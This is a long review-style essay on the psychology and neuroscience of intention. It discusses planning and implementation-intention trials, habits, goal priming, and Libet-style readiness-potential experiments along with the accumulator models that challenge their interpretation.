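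Planning looks more effective when people report their own behaviour than when it is measured objectively. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites a review of health behaviours in which planning had effects of 0.14 to 0.37 on objective measures and 0.19 to 0.77 on self-reported behaviour.

Some field trials have found small effects or none. Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported in 2011 that employees were about four percentage points more likely to get a flu vaccination if their reminder letter invited them to write down a date and time. The prompt worked at sites where the clinic was open on only one day, but not where employees could choose from several days.

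A trial at a private gym in the American Midwest tested whether planning helps people exercise, which they have to do repeatedly. Economists randomly divided 877 members into two groups and gave each group a different online form. They asked one group to choose the days and times of their workouts over the next two weeks, and offered to send them calendar invitations. They asked the other group to recall their workouts over the previous two weeks. According to the gym's records, the planners then averaged 2.3 visits and the others 2.6. The 95 per cent confidence interval ruled out an increase in visits from planning of more than 2 per cent.

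Yet the plans predicted behaviour well, since members were more than twice as likely to visit the gym on a day they had chosen as on any other day. Someone who only kept a record of plans and visits would therefore think the plans mattered, just as they would think the woman's intention mattered in the invented case of the friend with a car. Members probably chose days when they were likely to go anyway. Or planning may have made them go on the chosen days, but they then skipped days when they would otherwise have gone.

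Supporters of if–then planning could object that the gym members used a weak version of the technique, because they chose times on a form and did not have to link a cue to a response. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer found larger effects when plans had the if–then format, when people rehearsed them and when people were highly motivated. But *Theory-Based Interventions Combining Mental Simulation and Planning Techniques to Improve Physical Activity* reports null results from two other randomised trials. Planning seems to help a little on average, and to help more with single acts that people might forget than with exercise that they have to keep up.

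### Mele's argument from the planning experiments

In *Effective Intentions* (2009), the philosopher Alfred Mele used experiments on planning to argue that conscious intentions sometimes help to cause behaviour. In one early experiment, Sheina Orbell and colleagues asked some women to write down when and where they would examine their breasts in the next month. Among the women who strongly intended to do the examination, all of those who wrote a plan did it, compared with 53 per cent of those who did not write one. In another early experiment, Sarah Milne and colleagues found that 91 per cent of the students who planned when and where to exercise did so that week, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the others.

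Mele reasons that the planners consciously settled on a time and a place and the others mostly did not. Since the experimenters assigned people to the groups at random, the planners' conscious intentions probably help explain why more of them acted. Mele leaves open how conscious intentions relate to the brain processes that accompany them. The lower averages in later research don't undermine his argument, since he claims only that conscious intentions make a difference in some cases.

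One weakness is that the experimenters randomised an instruction to plan, which may have done more than produce plans. Someone who has to write down when she will exercise also gets a reminder, and may conclude that the researchers care about the answer. The coupon experiment mostly avoids this problem. Both groups thought about the coupon and made a plan, so the difference between 80 and 50 per cent probably came from what they planned.

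But this makes it harder to attribute the difference to consciousness. Both groups in the coupon experiment planned consciously, and only the content of their plans differed. The other experiments compared people who had made a conscious plan with people who had made no such plan. None of the experiments compared a conscious plan with an unconscious plan of the same content.

Suppose someone could link the alarm to the gym clothes in the woman's mind without her noticing. If she then went to the gym as often as she does after planning consciously, the link alone would explain the plan's effect, whether or not she had been conscious of making it. If she went less often, her awareness of the plan would have contributed something. Nobody has run this experiment, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

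Mele could reply that people can make such plans only consciously. Prestwich et al. describe forming one as "a conscious act of willing", and nobody has shown that people can form one while asleep. If Mele's reply is true, conscious planning creates the link and changes what people do. This seems right, and it is enough to refute the view that conscious plans have no bearing on later behaviour. But it leaves open what consciousness itself adds, because awareness of planning could be a by-product of the process that creates the link. The experiments also provide little evidence about proximal intentions, because the plan is supposed to work by sparing the woman a decision when her alarm rings.

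### Habits that bypass intentions

A habit also links a cue to a response, but people acquire it by repeating the response in the same setting. After a year of going to the gym every Monday, the woman may hear her alarm and be halfway to the bus before she has thought about the gym. She may set out even on a public holiday, when the gym is closed.

It is doubtful that implementation intentions work as "instant habits", as some psychologists have called them. In the experiments in *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity*, participants learned which responses earned which outcomes, and the researchers then changed the value of some outcomes. These plans helped participants learn, but made them do worse in the later test whether or not the value had changed. If the plans worked like habits, participants should have done worse only where the value had changed and they needed a new response.

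Many psychologists believe that a strong habit weakens the influence of intention on behaviour. Sheeran and Webb regard it as well established that intentions predict habitual behaviour less accurately. But they also report that experience with a behaviour makes intentions more stable, and that people are more likely to carry out stable intentions. They reconcile the two findings with a curve in which intentions predict behaviour better as people gain experience, then less well once the behaviour has become automatic.

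A systematic review of 52 studies found mixed support for the idea that habit weakens the link between intention and behaviour. The reviewers think the studies did not separate two situations. In one, habit and intention favour the same act, and the habit helps when the intention is weak. The woman may go on a Monday when she hardly feels like it, because she is used to going. In the other, they conflict, as when she has decided to start taking Mondays off. The reviewers conclude that she can then override the habit if she has enough self-control at that moment, but will tend to follow it if she is tired or distracted. They limit this claim to starting an activity. She may pack her bag in the same order out of habit every week, even if she deliberates each time about whether to go.

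Correlations can mislead here as well. Suppose 100 members of a gym have gone every Monday for years, and all of them go this Monday too. Because everyone goes, attendance cannot correlate with intention, whether they went out of habit or because they all intended to. The experiments that Webb and Sheeran pooled are more informative. Stronger intentions changed behaviour less in conditions that favour habit, so habits probably do bypass intentions to some extent, although the researchers did not assign people to have strong or weak habits.

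### Goals that people may pursue without knowing it

Habits produce fixed responses. The psychologist John Bargh made the bolder claim that people can also pursue goals unconsciously, adjusting what they do to reach an outcome just as they would if they had consciously chosen it. In experiments that he and his colleagues published in 2001, some participants searched a puzzle for words that included "win", "strive" and "succeed", while others searched for neutral words. The first group found more words in later puzzles. In another experiment, participants who had seen words about achievement were more likely to keep working after a voice on an intercom told them to stop. Psychologists call the activation of a goal by such cues "goal priming".

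Ruud Custers and Henk Aarts developed the idea in *The Unconscious Will* (2010). They argue that a cue can bring an outcome to mind without the person noticing, and that the person will put effort into reaching that outcome if it also has pleasant associations. In one of their experiments, words about exertion flashed on a screen too briefly for participants to notice. Participants squeezed a handgrip harder if pleasant words had accompanied the words about exertion.

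If Bargh is right, a person could sincerely state one goal while pursuing another. Sheeran and Webb describe a study in which participants who intended to drive safely were less likely to do so after the experimenters primed them with the goal of moving fast. Prestwich et al. report that an if–then plan protected participants from this effect.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating the basic finding. In 2013, Christine Harris and colleagues repeated Bargh's puzzle experiment with 98 participants and found no effect, and the averages pointed in the opposite direction. Bargh's team had reported a stronger effect after a five-minute delay, so Harris and colleagues added a delay in a second experiment, with 66 participants, and again found no effect. Larger projects have failed to reproduce related kinds of priming. In a well-known earlier experiment, people who had imagined a typical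 professor answered more trivia questions correctly than people who had imagined a football hooligan. When 23 laboratories repeated it with more than 4,000 participants, the two groups differed by only 0.14 percentage points.

Some of the evidence is positive. In 2016, Evan Weingarten and colleagues pooled 133 studies that exposed participants to words connected with an action or goal and then measured their behaviour. The average effect was 0.35, and it was larger for goals participants valued. They concluded that publication bias had inflated the average only slightly. But most of these studies come from a period when psychologists rarely registered their analyses in advance, and no statistical correction can fully make up for that. The failed replications are a reason to expect the true effect to be smaller.

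Even the successful experiments support a weaker claim than Bargh's. His participants could read the words in the puzzle and had already agreed to look for words. They were unaware only of the effect that some of the words had on how hard they tried. The results suggest that a cue can make people work harder at something they already consciously mean to do, but they do not show that people can take up a new goal and pursue it for hours or days without knowing that they have it.

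### Whether conscious thoughts cause behaviour

Roy Baumeister, E. J. Masicampo and Kathleen Vohs reviewed much of this research in *Do Conscious Thoughts Cause Behavior?* (2011). They looked for experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to think consciously in a particular way and then measured their behaviour. Besides planning, the experiments covered mentally practising a skill, taking another person's perspective and reflecting on past events. They concluded that the evidence for conscious causes of behaviour is strong and comes from many areas of psychology, but that conscious thought often influences behaviour indirectly and after a delay, and also depends on unconscious processes.

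The review gathers a wide range of evidence against the view, which some psychologists had inferred from priming experiments, that conscious thought does little or nothing. However, most of the experiments have the same weakness as the planning trials. People who practised a skill mentally did better than people who did not, but nobody compared them with people who had done the same practice unconsciously. The review also appeared before psychologists began repeating their classic experiments on a large scale, so some of its evidence is probably weaker than it seemed. Estimates of the effect of planning have fallen considerably since then.

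Baumeister and his colleagues think consciousness is most useful for letting things that are not present, such as next Monday's opening hours or a promise made last week, influence what a person does. They do not claim that a conscious thought directly sets the body moving. A person can think about such things long before she acts.

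## Libet's experiment and the argument that intentions come too late

The claim that conscious decisions come too late is about decisions to move immediately, such as the woman's decision to reach for her bag. It goes back to the early 1980s, when the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet tried to find out whether people become conscious of such a decision before or after their brains start preparing the movement.

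Libet built on a discovery that Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke published in 1965. When people move at a moment of their own choosing, the voltage at the top of the scalp slowly becomes more negative, starting up to a second or more before the movement. This change is called the readiness potential. Libet (1999) later explained that, on the traditional view of the will, a conscious intention commands the brain to act, so the intention should appear before the readiness potential or just as it begins. But he had thought it unlikely that people were conscious of deciding half a second or more before they moved.

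### The 1983 experiment

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, tested six right-handed college students, but the results come from five because one student's brain recordings were too poor to be of much use. After some training, each student came for six to eight half-day sessions. The student sat in a lounge chair about two metres from a small round screen. A spot of light circled the edge of the screen like the second hand of a clock, but each revolution took 2.56 seconds, so each "second" on the dial lasted about 43 milliseconds.

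At any time after the spot had gone round once, the student abruptly flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand. In most sessions, the researchers also told students to "let the urge to act appear on its own at any time", without planning when to move. Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active, which counted as the start of the movement. A few seconds later, the student reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move, which gave the time called W. The researchers also described the experience as an "intention" or "decision", but students usually chose "wanting" or "urge".

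Meanwhile, electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity. The readiness potential before a single movement is too faint to pick out from the brain's other activity, so the researchers lined up the recordings of 40 movements by the moment the muscle became active and averaged them. Averaging tends to cancel out activity unrelated to the movement, leaving the activity that regularly came before the movement. Each series of 40 movements gave them one readiness potential and one average W.

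To check how well students could use the clock, the researchers sometimes gave them a faint pulse on the hand at an unpredictable time and asked when they had felt it. On average, the students placed the pulse 47 milliseconds too early. If they made the same error with their urges, the true W was about 150 milliseconds before the movement rather than the reported average of 204, which would make the conscious intention even later.

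The table shows the results for all 37 series, in milliseconds before the muscle became active. Libet and his colleagues sorted the series by the shape and timing of the readiness potential and by whether the student remembered planning any of the movements.

| Kind of series | Number of series | Onset of readiness potential | W | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I: some movements planned | 12 | 1,025 | 233 | about 800 |
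| Type II: all movements spontaneous | 20 | 535 | 192 | about 350 |
| Type III: all spontaneous, late onset | 5 | 270 | 183 | about 90 |

In every series, the readiness potential began before the average W, the time at which participants reported first being aware of wanting to move. Libet and his colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a spontaneous voluntary act unconsciously.

Later papers give different figures for the onset. *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* (Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar, 2016) puts it at about 550 milliseconds. This is Libet's own rounded figure for the 20 type II series, which contain about 800 movements that the students reported as spontaneous. *Volition and the Brain* (Frith and Haggard, 2018) gives an average of 635 milliseconds and a range from 1,200 to 225. The 1983 paper contains no such average. The range is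 so wide that the average must include both planned and spontaneous movements, but it can't cover all the series, because the earliest onset in the paper is 1,400 milliseconds and the average of all 37 series is about 660. The figure to use for spontaneous movements is 550 milliseconds.

### Later experiments with hands, scanners and single neurons

In 1999, Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer asked whether the readiness potential causes the awareness of intending to move. Eight participants watched a similar clock and pressed a key with the left or right index finger. In some blocks they always used the same hand, and in others they chose a hand each time. Besides the readiness potential, Haggard and Eimer measured the lateralised readiness potential, the extra negative voltage over the side of the brain opposite the hand about to move. It reflects preparation to move one particular hand.

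They then divided each participant's trials into those with an early W and those with a late one. If the readiness potential caused the awareness, it should have started earlier in the early-W trials, but if anything it tended to start later. The lateralised potential did start earlier in those trials, at 906 milliseconds before the key press compared with 713 in the late-W trials. Haggard and Eimer concluded that the process behind the lateralised potential might cause the awareness, and that the one behind the ordinary readiness potential does not. They compared average times rather than predicting individual choices, so their experiment has no accuracy rate.

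*Free Will and Neuroscience*, a review article, infers from this result that people become aware of choosing a hand only after the brain has made the decision. But the inference depends on how researchers decide when the potential begins. Haggard and Eimer tried a stricter method, which put the onset 377 milliseconds later on average. In trials with an early W, this correction moves the start of the lateralised potential to about 529 milliseconds before the key press. The average W in those trials was 530 milliseconds before it, so the gap disappears, although a gap of about 160 milliseconds remains in the other trials. The finding itself is also fragile. Removing either one of two participants would have made it statistically non-significant, and Frith and Haggard cite a 2013 paper by Schlegel and colleagues, who failed to reproduce it with a larger sample.

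*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) examined a much longer stretch of brain activity before each decision. Participants lay in a brain scanner and watched a stream of letters that changed every half-second. When they felt the urge, they chose the left or right button, pressed it immediately and remembered which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They waited 21.6 seconds on average before pressing. In 88.6 per cent of trials, they reported deciding within the last second before the press.

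The researchers trained a computer program to predict from local patterns of brain activity which button a participant would choose. Participants used both buttons equally often, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The program was right about 60 per cent of the time with scans taken seven seconds before the conscious decision from two regions, one at the very front of the brain and one in the parietal cortex. Brain scanners measure a change in blood flow that lags behind the activity of neurons, so Soon and colleagues estimate that the relevant activity began up to 10 seconds before the decision.

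An accuracy of 60 per cent means the program got about 10 more presses right in every 100 than guessing would. One might expect a better score if the brain had already settled on a button seven seconds earlier, but a scanner blurs together the activity of many neurons and could miss most of what distinguishes a decision for the left from one for the right. The result therefore fits both a finished decision that the scanner detects poorly and a slight early leaning towards one side. In a press release distributed by the German science news service idw, the researchers said they did not yet know where in the brain the final decision is made.

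Recordings from inside the brain are much more precise. For *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex* (2011), Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman recorded from 12 epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The patients did Libet's task by pressing a key, and on average they placed W 193 milliseconds before the press. The electrodes picked up 1,019 units, of which about a third were single neurons and the rest were small clusters of cells that the researchers could not separate.

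In the medial frontal lobe, 128 of 760 neurons fired faster or slower than usual during the 400 milliseconds before W, and 55 had already changed their firing rate one second before it. Using the activity of 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements, the researchers could detect on single trials that a decision to move was coming, with more than 80 per cent accuracy 700 milliseconds before W. Guessing whether a decision was coming would be right half the time if both answers were equally common. The accuracy is higher than in Soon's experiment, but the prediction comes much closer to the movement, and most of the patients did not choose which hand to move.

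### The argument in four premises

These experiments show that brain activity related to a movement starts before people report deciding to make it. To get from there to the claim that conscious intentions do not cause actions, one needs something like the following premises:

1. The onset of the readiness potential marks the brain's decision to move.
2. W marks the time at which the intention to move becomes conscious.
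3. If the brain began the process leading to a movement before the intention became conscious, the conscious intention did not cause the movement.
4. What holds for these movements holds for action in general.

One can replace the readiness potential in premise 1 with the activity that Soon or Fried recorded in later experiments. Libet did not accept the whole argument. He thought that people could consciously veto a movement in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds before it, and he did not extend his conclusion to acts that people deliberate about. Premise 1 depends on what the readiness potential measures, and premise 2 depends on how accurately people can time their own intentions. Even if both are true, the argument also requires premises 3 and 4.

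### Whether an earlier cause rules out a later one

In a published exchange, Haggard and Libet discuss a blunt version of premise 3, that if the conscious intention comes after the onset of the readiness potential, it must be a consequence of brain activity rather than its cause. Frith and Haggard trace this reasoning to the principle that causes must precede their effects. The principle is right, so the conscious intention did not cause the onset of the readiness potential. But on Libet's figures, the intention preceded the movement by about 200 milliseconds, so the principle allows it to have caused the movement.

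Unconscious brain activity could produce a conscious intention, which then produces the movement. The intention would still be a cause, though not the first one. Mele compares this to a lit fuse attached to a firecracker. The burning of the last centimetre has an earlier cause, yet it still sets off the firecracker, and if someone cuts off that centimetre before the flame arrives, the firecracker doesn't explode. Similarly, the woman's intention can get her to the gym even if a friend's call prompted it.

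The timing also fits a second possibility, in which the early activity produces both the conscious intention and the movement, by separate routes. The intention would then predict the movement without causing it, like the barometer reading. To tell the two possibilities apart, an experimenter would have to prevent the intention without changing the rest of the brain's activity, and see whether the wrist still moved. Libet measured the timing of these events but did not intervene on any of them. Neither did the three later experiments, however early or accurate their predictions.

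One detail of Libet's experiment gives the second possibility some support. In three series, students said that a few of their movements had surprised them because they had noticed no urge beforehand. Perhaps, then, a movement of this kind doesn't need a conscious intention. But the students may have had an urge and forgotten it within seconds. And even if some movements happen without a conscious intention, others may still depend on one.

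Premise 3 is therefore false as a general rule. It holds only if a conscious intention must start the whole process to cause anything. Libet's results are a problem for people who believe this, and the traditional view he set out to test does seem to include it. Frith and Haggard note that a materialist neuroscientist may find the results unsurprising, since she already thinks that conscious experience is a consequence of brain activity. She may still wonder whether the conscious side of that activity has any effects of its own, but she would have the same worry if W had come first.

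Premise 3 may seem more convincing than it is because people often sum up these experiments by saying that the brain decides before we do. *Who's this 'we', Dr Soon?* (Practical Ethics, 2008) replies that whether this is true depends on who "we" are. The summary may be accurate if "we" refers only to our conscious selves, but if a person is the whole of her brain, mind and body, she made the decision herself and became aware of it a little later.

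### From wrist movements to decisions that matter

Before the spot began to move, each of Libet's students had agreed to flex their wrist and knew roughly when they would do it. Cheron and Cebolla (2026), in *The performance of mind*, argue that the students had therefore consciously decided to move before the readiness potential began, and that only their awareness of the exact moment came late. In the terms used for the woman and the gym, the students had a distal intention. It had roughly the form of an implementation intention: "If I feel the urge after the first revolution, I will flex my wrist." A student who had refused to take part would be very unlikely to have flexed one wrist 40 times in a row.

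A defender of premise 4 could answer that the student's decision to take part must also have begun with brain activity the student was unaware of. That may well be true, although Libet did not time it. But it would show that the decision had no effect only if earlier causes ruled out later ones, which is premise 3 again. The experiment therefore gives no reason to doubt that distal intentions affect what people do. It concerns the last step, in which a person who has already decided to move chooses when to do so, or in Soon's experiment, when and with which hand.

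Libet and his colleagues admitted that they had studied only "one very limited form" of voluntary act. They expected their conclusion to extend to other fairly spontaneous acts, but not necessarily to those that people deliberate about. John-Dylan Haynes, who led Soon's study, similarly conceded in an interview that decisions such as which house to buy or which job to take are hard to reproduce in a brain scanner (quoted in Why Evolution Is True, *The “free will” experiment*, 2010).

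Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared arbitrary choices with consequential ones. Their 18 participants first rated non-profit organisations. They then saw the organisations in pairs and pressed a left or right key as soon as they had decided between them. In deliberate blocks, participants chose which of the two should receive a $1,000 donation. In arbitrary blocks, each organisation would receive $500 whichever key they pressed. The screen and the finger movements were the same in both conditions.

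Participants did treat the two kinds of choice differently. They took an average of 2.3 seconds to make the deliberate choices and 1.0 second to make the arbitrary ones. Their deliberate choices matched their earlier ratings 91 per cent of the time, compared with a near-chance 52 per cent for the arbitrary ones.

Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential in the last half-second before arbitrary choices, but no voltage significantly different from zero before deliberate ones. The lateralised potential was much the same in both conditions, so the final preparation of the hand seems not to have differed. To test whether the readiness potential was missing only because deliberate choices took longer, they compared each participant's faster deliberate choices with the slower arbitrary ones. The difference in brain activity remained, even though the average times were now within a quarter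 of a second of each other.

The evidence that the readiness potential is weaker before deliberate choices is better than the evidence that it is absent. With only 18 participants, a small potential could easily go undetected. Five of them did show a significant downward drift before deliberate choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones. The main analysis did not settle whether the potential was absent or just small. A second analysis, which measured the voltage against a different baseline, favoured absence by about three to one.

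The readiness potential does not appear as clearly before a decision about $1,000 as before a meaningless key press. It should if it marks the brain's decision to act in general, so we cannot assume that Libet's finding carries over to choices people make for reasons. But the experiment does not show that conscious thought produced the donations. Participants pressed a key as soon as they had decided and did not report a W, so we cannot tell whether activity elsewhere in the brain came before their awareness of the choice.

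Defenders of Libet's reading can use this gap to support their view. Maoz and colleagues themselves suggest that a different part of the brain weighs up the options in deliberate choices, and an electrode at the top of the head might not pick up activity there. A deliberate decision could begin unconsciously in that region without affecting the readiness potential. After all, Soon and colleagues found their earliest signals in areas that Libet's electrodes were not designed to measure.

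Defenders can also argue that simple and reasoned actions are less different than they look. *Voluntary action as problem-solving* describes a brain-scanning experiment in which 26 participants worked on the Tower of London, a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead. When participants worked out the moves themselves, the active brain areas overlapped with those associated with simple voluntary movements. In Libet's own data, the readiness potential still occurred in the series where students had planned some of their movements, and it began earlier.

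These replies show only that unconscious processes might start deliberate decisions. Two tasks can use the same brain areas but differ in how they relate to awareness. Even when Libet's students planned ahead, they were planning when to make a pointless movement and had no reason to prefer one moment to another. Soon's result also cannot simply be transferred to the donation decisions. Participants usually decided within two or three seconds of seeing the two names, so brain activity seven seconds before the key press could not have contained a choice between organisations they had not yet seen.

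It could have reflected preferences that participants already had. But they had stated those preferences when they rated the organisations, and their ratings predicted 91 per cent of the deliberate choices, far more than the 60 per cent that Soon's program predicted from brain scans. A choice can be predictable even if conscious thought played a part in it.

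## What the readiness potential measures

The first premise of the argument from Libet's experiment is that the brain decides to move when the readiness potential begins. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* (Armstrong, Sale and Cunnington, 2018) describes the traditional account behind this premise, in which the slow drift in voltage reflects a chain of events that makes the motor cortex more and more excitable until the person moves. But some neuroscientists now argue that much of the drift comes from random background activity, which becomes a smooth slope when researchers average their recordings.

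### How averaging can create a slope

Libet lined up his recordings by the moment of movement and averaged them, a method called back-averaging. The average can have a shape that none of the individual recordings has. Suppose the voltage drops suddenly by 10 microvolts in each of five trials, but at a different time in each: 1,000, 800, 600, 400 and 200 milliseconds before the movement. The average then falls in five steps of 2 microvolts. With 40 trials and 40 different times, the steps would blend into a slope. The slope would begin a second before the movement, although in most trials the voltage would not yet have dropped.

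Researchers who use back-averaging also look only at the stretches of activity that end in a movement. This is like studying a river whose level wanders up and down by averaging the records of the ten days before each flood. The average will climb smoothly towards the top of the bank, because the river must be high to flood, and a river that is high today was probably fairly high yesterday. But the river may have been just as high in many other weeks and then gone down again, so whatever happened on the day the average starts to climb need not have made a flood inevitable.

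The level of brain activity at one moment is related to its level shortly before. So if people tend to move when random activity in the motor system happens to be high, the average of recordings aligned to movement will show a gradual build-up beforehand. Equally large fluctuations that didn't lead to movement will be missing from the average, because there was no movement to align them to.

### The accumulator model

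Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. Psychologists already used similar models for decisions about what people see. A driver who sees a dark shape in fog, for example, collects evidence from moment to moment and brakes when the total is large enough. Libet's participants had no evidence to collect, since he had told them to move whenever they felt like it. Schurger and colleagues therefore replaced the evidence with a weak constant push, which represents the participants' knowledge that they are supposed to move at some point, and added random noise. At each small step in time, a running total x changes by

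(I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

and when x reaches a threshold, β, the person moves.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| x | The running total | Starts at 0 |
| I | The constant push towards moving | 0.11 |
| k | The leak, or how fast the total drains away | 0.5 |
| ξ | A random number with an average of 0, drawn afresh at each step | Usually between −2 and 2 |
| c | The strength of the noise | 0.1 |
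| Δt | The length of a step, in seconds | 0.001 |
| β | The threshold for moving | 0.298 |

The push adds 0.11 × 0.001, or 0.00011, at every step. The noise adds about 0.00316 (0.1 × √0.001) times the random number. Suppose the first three random numbers are 0.5, −1.2 and 0.8. The total goes from 0 to 0.00169, then down to −0.00199, then up to 0.00065. The leak hardly matters yet, because it is proportional to the total, which is still close to zero.

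In a single step, the noise is usually much larger than the push, but over many steps the random numbers partly cancel. After a second, the push has added 0.11, while the noise has typically moved the total up or down by about 0.1. The leak grows as the total rises. When x is 0.22, the leak removes as much as the push adds, so without noise the total would level off there and never reach 0.298. The person moves when a run of mostly positive noise raises the total to 0.298. Such runs are common, because the noise makes the total wander by about 0.1 around its usual level. Their effect also fades slowly. If the noise stopped, half of any excess over that level would remain 1.4 seconds later.

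Schurger and colleagues chose I, k and β so that the model reproduced how long participants waited before pressing a button. They then simulated 1,000 trials with the same values, lined them up at the moment x crossed the threshold, averaged x across trials at each point before it, and inverted the result because the readiness potential is negative. The resulting curve accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the participants' real readiness potential between 3 seconds and 150 milliseconds before the press. Values close to the chosen ones gave a worse match, so the researchers could not have expected this agreement from fitting the waiting times alone.

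Participants who waited a long time in one trial tended to wait a long time in the next, but the model treats trials as independent. Noise in the brain is also less independent from one moment to the next than the noise in the model's equation. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, explored a version of the model in which the noise at one moment depends on the noise before it.

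### Why the early slope would not mark a decision

Schurger and colleagues use "decision" only for the moment when the total crosses the threshold and the brain commits to moving now, which they place about 150 milliseconds before the button press. Their participants reported first feeling the urge to move 152 milliseconds before the press on average, so on this model there is no long gap between the decision and awareness of it.

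A second before the press, the total is on average higher than usual. But a similar rise at another time might fade without any movement. Someone watching the total at that moment would know only that the person was somewhat more likely than usual to move soon.

Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, show that movement in the model depends on the push as well as random noise, although some summaries make it sound as if noise alone causes it. In 10,000 simulated trials, the push had contributed an average of 0.7 by the time the total crossed the threshold, while the contribution of the noise averaged zero. In trials with long waits, the noise had mostly held the total back and then helped it over the threshold at the end. Without the push, participants would have taken implausibly long to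 move. The model therefore needs the push to explain why a participant presses within half a minute, while the noise explains why she presses after seven seconds rather than five.

The push presumably comes from the participant's agreement to press the button. If so, her distal intention brings her close to moving, and chance determines exactly when she moves. Schurger and colleagues compare this to someone who puts a cup of coffee within reach while reading the newspaper. She intends to drink it and will reach for it sooner or later, but there may be no reason why she does so at one moment rather than half a second later. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured the push directly or tested whether changing someone's intention changes the push.

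The same reasoning applies to some of the other early signals. Fried and colleagues also analysed only stretches of recording that ended in a movement, so the gradual changes they recorded in neurons may partly reflect fluctuations that happened to lead to one. A model with a single total cannot explain how Soon and colleagues could predict which button people would press, but Schurger and colleagues suggest that such early leanings towards one side may also reflect random fluctuations.

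### Two tests of what the signal means

If activity in the motor system is always rising and falling, it should affect how fast people respond to an unpredictable signal. Schurger and colleagues tested this by repeating Libet's task with interruptions. Participants heard clicks at random times and had to press the button as quickly as possible after each one. If this activity was already near the threshold for movement when the click came, the response should be faster. The voltage before the click should therefore be more negative when the response is fast than when it is slow.

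The researchers used brain recordings from 13 people to compare each person's fastest third of responses with their slowest third. In the half-second before the click, the voltage was indeed more negative on trials with fast responses. The participants could not have been preparing to respond to the click, because they did not know when it would come. The researchers asked them to say "coincidence" if they had been about to press anyway, and excluded those trials, about 4 per cent of the total. Fast responses also didn't cluster late in the trials, which they would have done if participants had simply become readier to move the longer they waited.

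A defender of Libet could answer that the brain unconsciously starts to prepare a movement several times in each trial and usually stops before the movement happens. Schurger and colleagues reply that this is essentially their own view, with "preparation" in place of "fluctuation". If most of these preparations don't lead to movement, the start of one is not a decision to move. But they claim only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous activity, and accept that their experiment doesn't prove that it does.

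Trevena and Miller (2010), in *Brain preparation before a voluntary action*, asked whether the brain activity is specific to movement. Participants waited for a tone that came at an unpredictable time, then decided whether to tap a key or do nothing. The researchers found no evidence that the electrical signs of preparation were stronger before decisions to move than before decisions not to move. *Free Will and Neuroscience* cites a similar result from Alexander and colleagues, who found a readiness potential before decisions that people made without moving, and no significant difference in its size when they did move.

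In Trevena and Miller's experiment, however, a tone told participants when to decide, whereas Libet's participants chose the moment themselves. Participants who knew they might have to tap quickly could also have prepared to tap in every trial, then relaxed when they decided not to. The signal would then reflect preparation after all, but not a decision to move, because it would also have appeared when people decided not to move. The experiment could also have missed a small difference between the two conditions, so the result is not conclusive.

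### Rival explanations of the slope

Some evidence supports the traditional account. Armstrong and colleagues describe an experiment in which the readiness potential was larger when participants moved an elbow and a finger, together or one after the other, than when they made a single simple movement. Other studies found that it also varies with the force of the movement. This suggests that at least part of the potential depends on what the person is about to do, and the accumulator model does not include a term for that. From about 400 milliseconds before the movement, the slope also includes the lateralised potential, which is specific to the limb about to move. Schurger and colleagues do not dispute that the brain prepares movements. They apply their model only up to 150 milliseconds before the press, and attribute the activity after that to carrying out the movement.

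Even if the early slope reflects preparation, a person can prepare for something before deciding to do it. The woman might put on her gym shoes while she is still deciding whether to go. The traditional account's first premise therefore requires evidence that the brain had already decided to move when the slope began, not only that it had started to prepare.

Bogler and colleagues consider a third explanation, taken from another model of perceptual decisions, the linear ballistic accumulator. In this model, the total has a random starting point and a random rate of increase, both set at the start of the trial. In their simulation, the threshold is 6,000. A total that starts at 3,000 crosses it after 3,000 steps if it rises by 1 at each step, or after 6,000 steps if it rises by 0.5. Because no noise is added during the trial, the starting point and rate determine from the outset when the person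 will move.

This model fits both the waiting times and the shape of the readiness potential. It also predicts the result of the experiment with clicks, because a total that is already closer to the threshold when the click comes has less far to climb. These findings therefore cannot show that random fluctuations during the trial produce the slope. Nobody has directly observed the fluctuations in Schurger's model, and Bogler and colleagues call the evidence for them indirect.

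The ballistic model implies that something fixes the time of the movement seconds before the person is aware of any urge. Defenders of Libet may find this attractive, but that something need not be a decision. Bogler and colleagues suggest that the rate could reflect how motivated or impulsive the person is in that trial, and a person can feel impatient without having decided to press a button in six seconds' time. The start of the readiness potential would not have any special importance either, because neither kind of accumulator contains a specific event that sets off the slope, as Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) point out in *Probing for intentions*.

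The three accounts make different predictions about single trials. On the ballistic model, anyone who measured the total and its rate of increase early in a trial could work out when the person would move. On Schurger's model they could not, because much of the noise that determines the timing has yet to occur. On the traditional account, preparation should begin at an identifiable point in each trial and follow much the same course every time. These predictions are hard to check with scalp electrodes, which pick up a mixture of signals from many parts of the brain. Bogler and colleagues suggest recording from inside the brains of patients who already have implanted electrodes.

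Bogler and colleagues discuss an experiment by Murakami and colleagues in which rats could take a small water reward at once or wait for a larger one, and sometimes gave up waiting. The activity of some neurons, mostly around or before the start of the trial, predicted how long a rat would wait. Other neurons became more active in the last few hundred milliseconds before the rat moved. The early signals seem to fit the ballistic model better than Schurger's. But the rats may have had expectations about when the water would come, while Libet's participants had nothing to wait for.

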